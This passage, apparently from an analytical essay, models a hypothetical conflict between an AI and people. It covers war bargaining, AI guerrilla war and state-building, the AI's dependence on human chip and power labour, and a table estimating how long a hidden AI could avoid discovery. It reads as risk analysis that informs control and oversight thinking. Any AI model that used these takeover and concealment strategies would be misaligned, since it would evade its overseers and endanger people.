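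War wastes resources, so some division of them is usually better for both sides than fighting. Suppose an AI and people are disputing 100 units, war would destroy 10 of them, and the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning the rest. The AI can expect 27 units from war and people can expect 63. Any settlement that gives the AI between 27 and 37 units, and people the remainder, is better for both.

Such a settlement can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its own chances at 50 per cent, it will demand at least 45 units while people still demand 63, but there are only 100 to share. Goldstein thinks such errors are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war between AI and people to learn from.

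A settlement can also fail because the AI is getting stronger. Suppose its chance of winning a war will rise from 30 per cent now to 95 per cent in a second period, and that a war now would settle both periods. If people fight now, they can expect 63 units in each period, or 126 in total. If they wait, they can get at most 114.5, with all 100 units now and 14.5 later. They would therefore do better to fight, even if the AI offered them everything it currently had. This is the commitment problem in Mohseni's Theorem 5, with war in place of a halt.

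Goldstein suggests that a conflict with AI might be fought as a guerrilla war inside a country, most likely one with a weak government, and that an AI victory there could create an AI state. He doesn't say how the guerrillas would supply themselves. Weak states suit human guerrillas because the army cannot reach every village that might feed them, but AI guerrillas would need advanced chips, which come from elsewhere. An AI that won would have territory but would still need trading partners. Goldstein thinks trade promotes peace because both sides would lose if trade ended.

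He also points out that data centres may be in cities, where they could be hard to attack without killing civilians. An AI might then get some protection from the people living around it, even if they wanted it to lose.

### How much human work AI still needs

An AI that grows by copying itself needs more chips, which for now are made by people. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* notes that companies have doubled their AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population could double.

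A firmware engineer quoted in the Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025) said that thousands of people had helped produce a single chip design. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses diamond saws from Japan, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and lithography machines from one Dutch company. Globaia's *AI Chain* maps 109 stages of the AI supply chain in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. According to Mohseni, leverage over an AI would lie at stages like these.

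In his debate with Cotra about when AI could survive without people, Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on what those workers know, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

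Data centres also need people to build and power them. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a single data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, and its demand can swing fast enough to strain the grid. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* counts skilled labour as a constraint on AI, alongside chips and power, because data centres need electricians, pipefitters and welders. The main American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade.

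An AI hidden on a few rented servers would depend on all this work for years. By AI Impacts' figures, chips wear out before the average insurgency ends, so an AI that started with new chips would probably have to replace all of them during a campaign of that length.

Robots would have to take over the physical work, and they are improving. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes Gemini Robotics 2, a Google DeepMind model that can make a humanoid robot walk across a room and tidy up. The model makes robots more useful, but a person can still do the same chore much better and more easily.

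Small failures add up when a job has many steps. A robot that succeeds at a single task 60 per cent of the time would finish a job of five such tasks in a row about 8 per cent of the time. Even with 95 per cent success at each task, it would fail at more than one job in five, and somebody would have to put things right.

Cotra thinks the main thing holding robots back is their control software, which would improve along with the rest of AI. Lee instead blames their hardware, which lacks the human hand's sense of touch and breaks down too often. Better software will not keep motors from wearing out. The supply of robots also depends on governments. The Next Web reports that many humanoids come from China and that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots.

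An AI may not need robots to replace every human worker. Cotra describes an intermediate stage in which an AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces, relying on their physical labour but not their expertise. Lee agrees this could be possible at least a decade before robots can do everything, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. Some people already do paid errands for software, but those errands don't include the work needed to keep a chip factory running.

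### Whom delay favours

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to sustain itself without people by 2036, and that this could happen within five years. Lee's middle estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10 per cent. The difference matters a great deal to an AI that plans to hide until it no longer needs people. The table shows the chance that such an AI stays undiscovered, assuming the risk of discovery is the same every month.

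| Monthly risk of discovery | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 9% | 0.0005% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 89% | 55% |

A cautious AI could reasonably hope to avoid discovery until it no longer needed people if Cotra's timetable is right, but on Lee's timetable it would need extraordinary luck or a risk of discovery close to zero.

The risk would change over time. Americans' growing distrust of AI and of new data centres should raise it. Davidson and colleagues expect methods of finding hidden loyalties in AI systems to improve, and the same methods should help find hidden aims. They also warn that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models.

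Automation reduces both an AI's need for human helpers and the number of people who could report it. A company that replaces its engineers with AI has fewer people who might notice something wrong, and a data centre without technicians has nobody to question an unexplained load.

If people believe that time favours AI, they have a reason to stop it early. Goldstein points out that a rising power may foresee this and strike first. An AI might therefore abandon a protracted strategy for a sudden attack, although it would be attacking while it still needed people to keep its machines running.

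Time could also help AI in general but not the particular model that is waiting. Guerrillas can train and gain experience while they hide, but a model doesn't improve while its files sit unchanged on a server. Meanwhile, developers keep releasing stronger models, which people can use to look for it. By the time robots can run a chip factory, a much newer AI will probably be controlling them, and it would have no particular reason to share the old model's aims.
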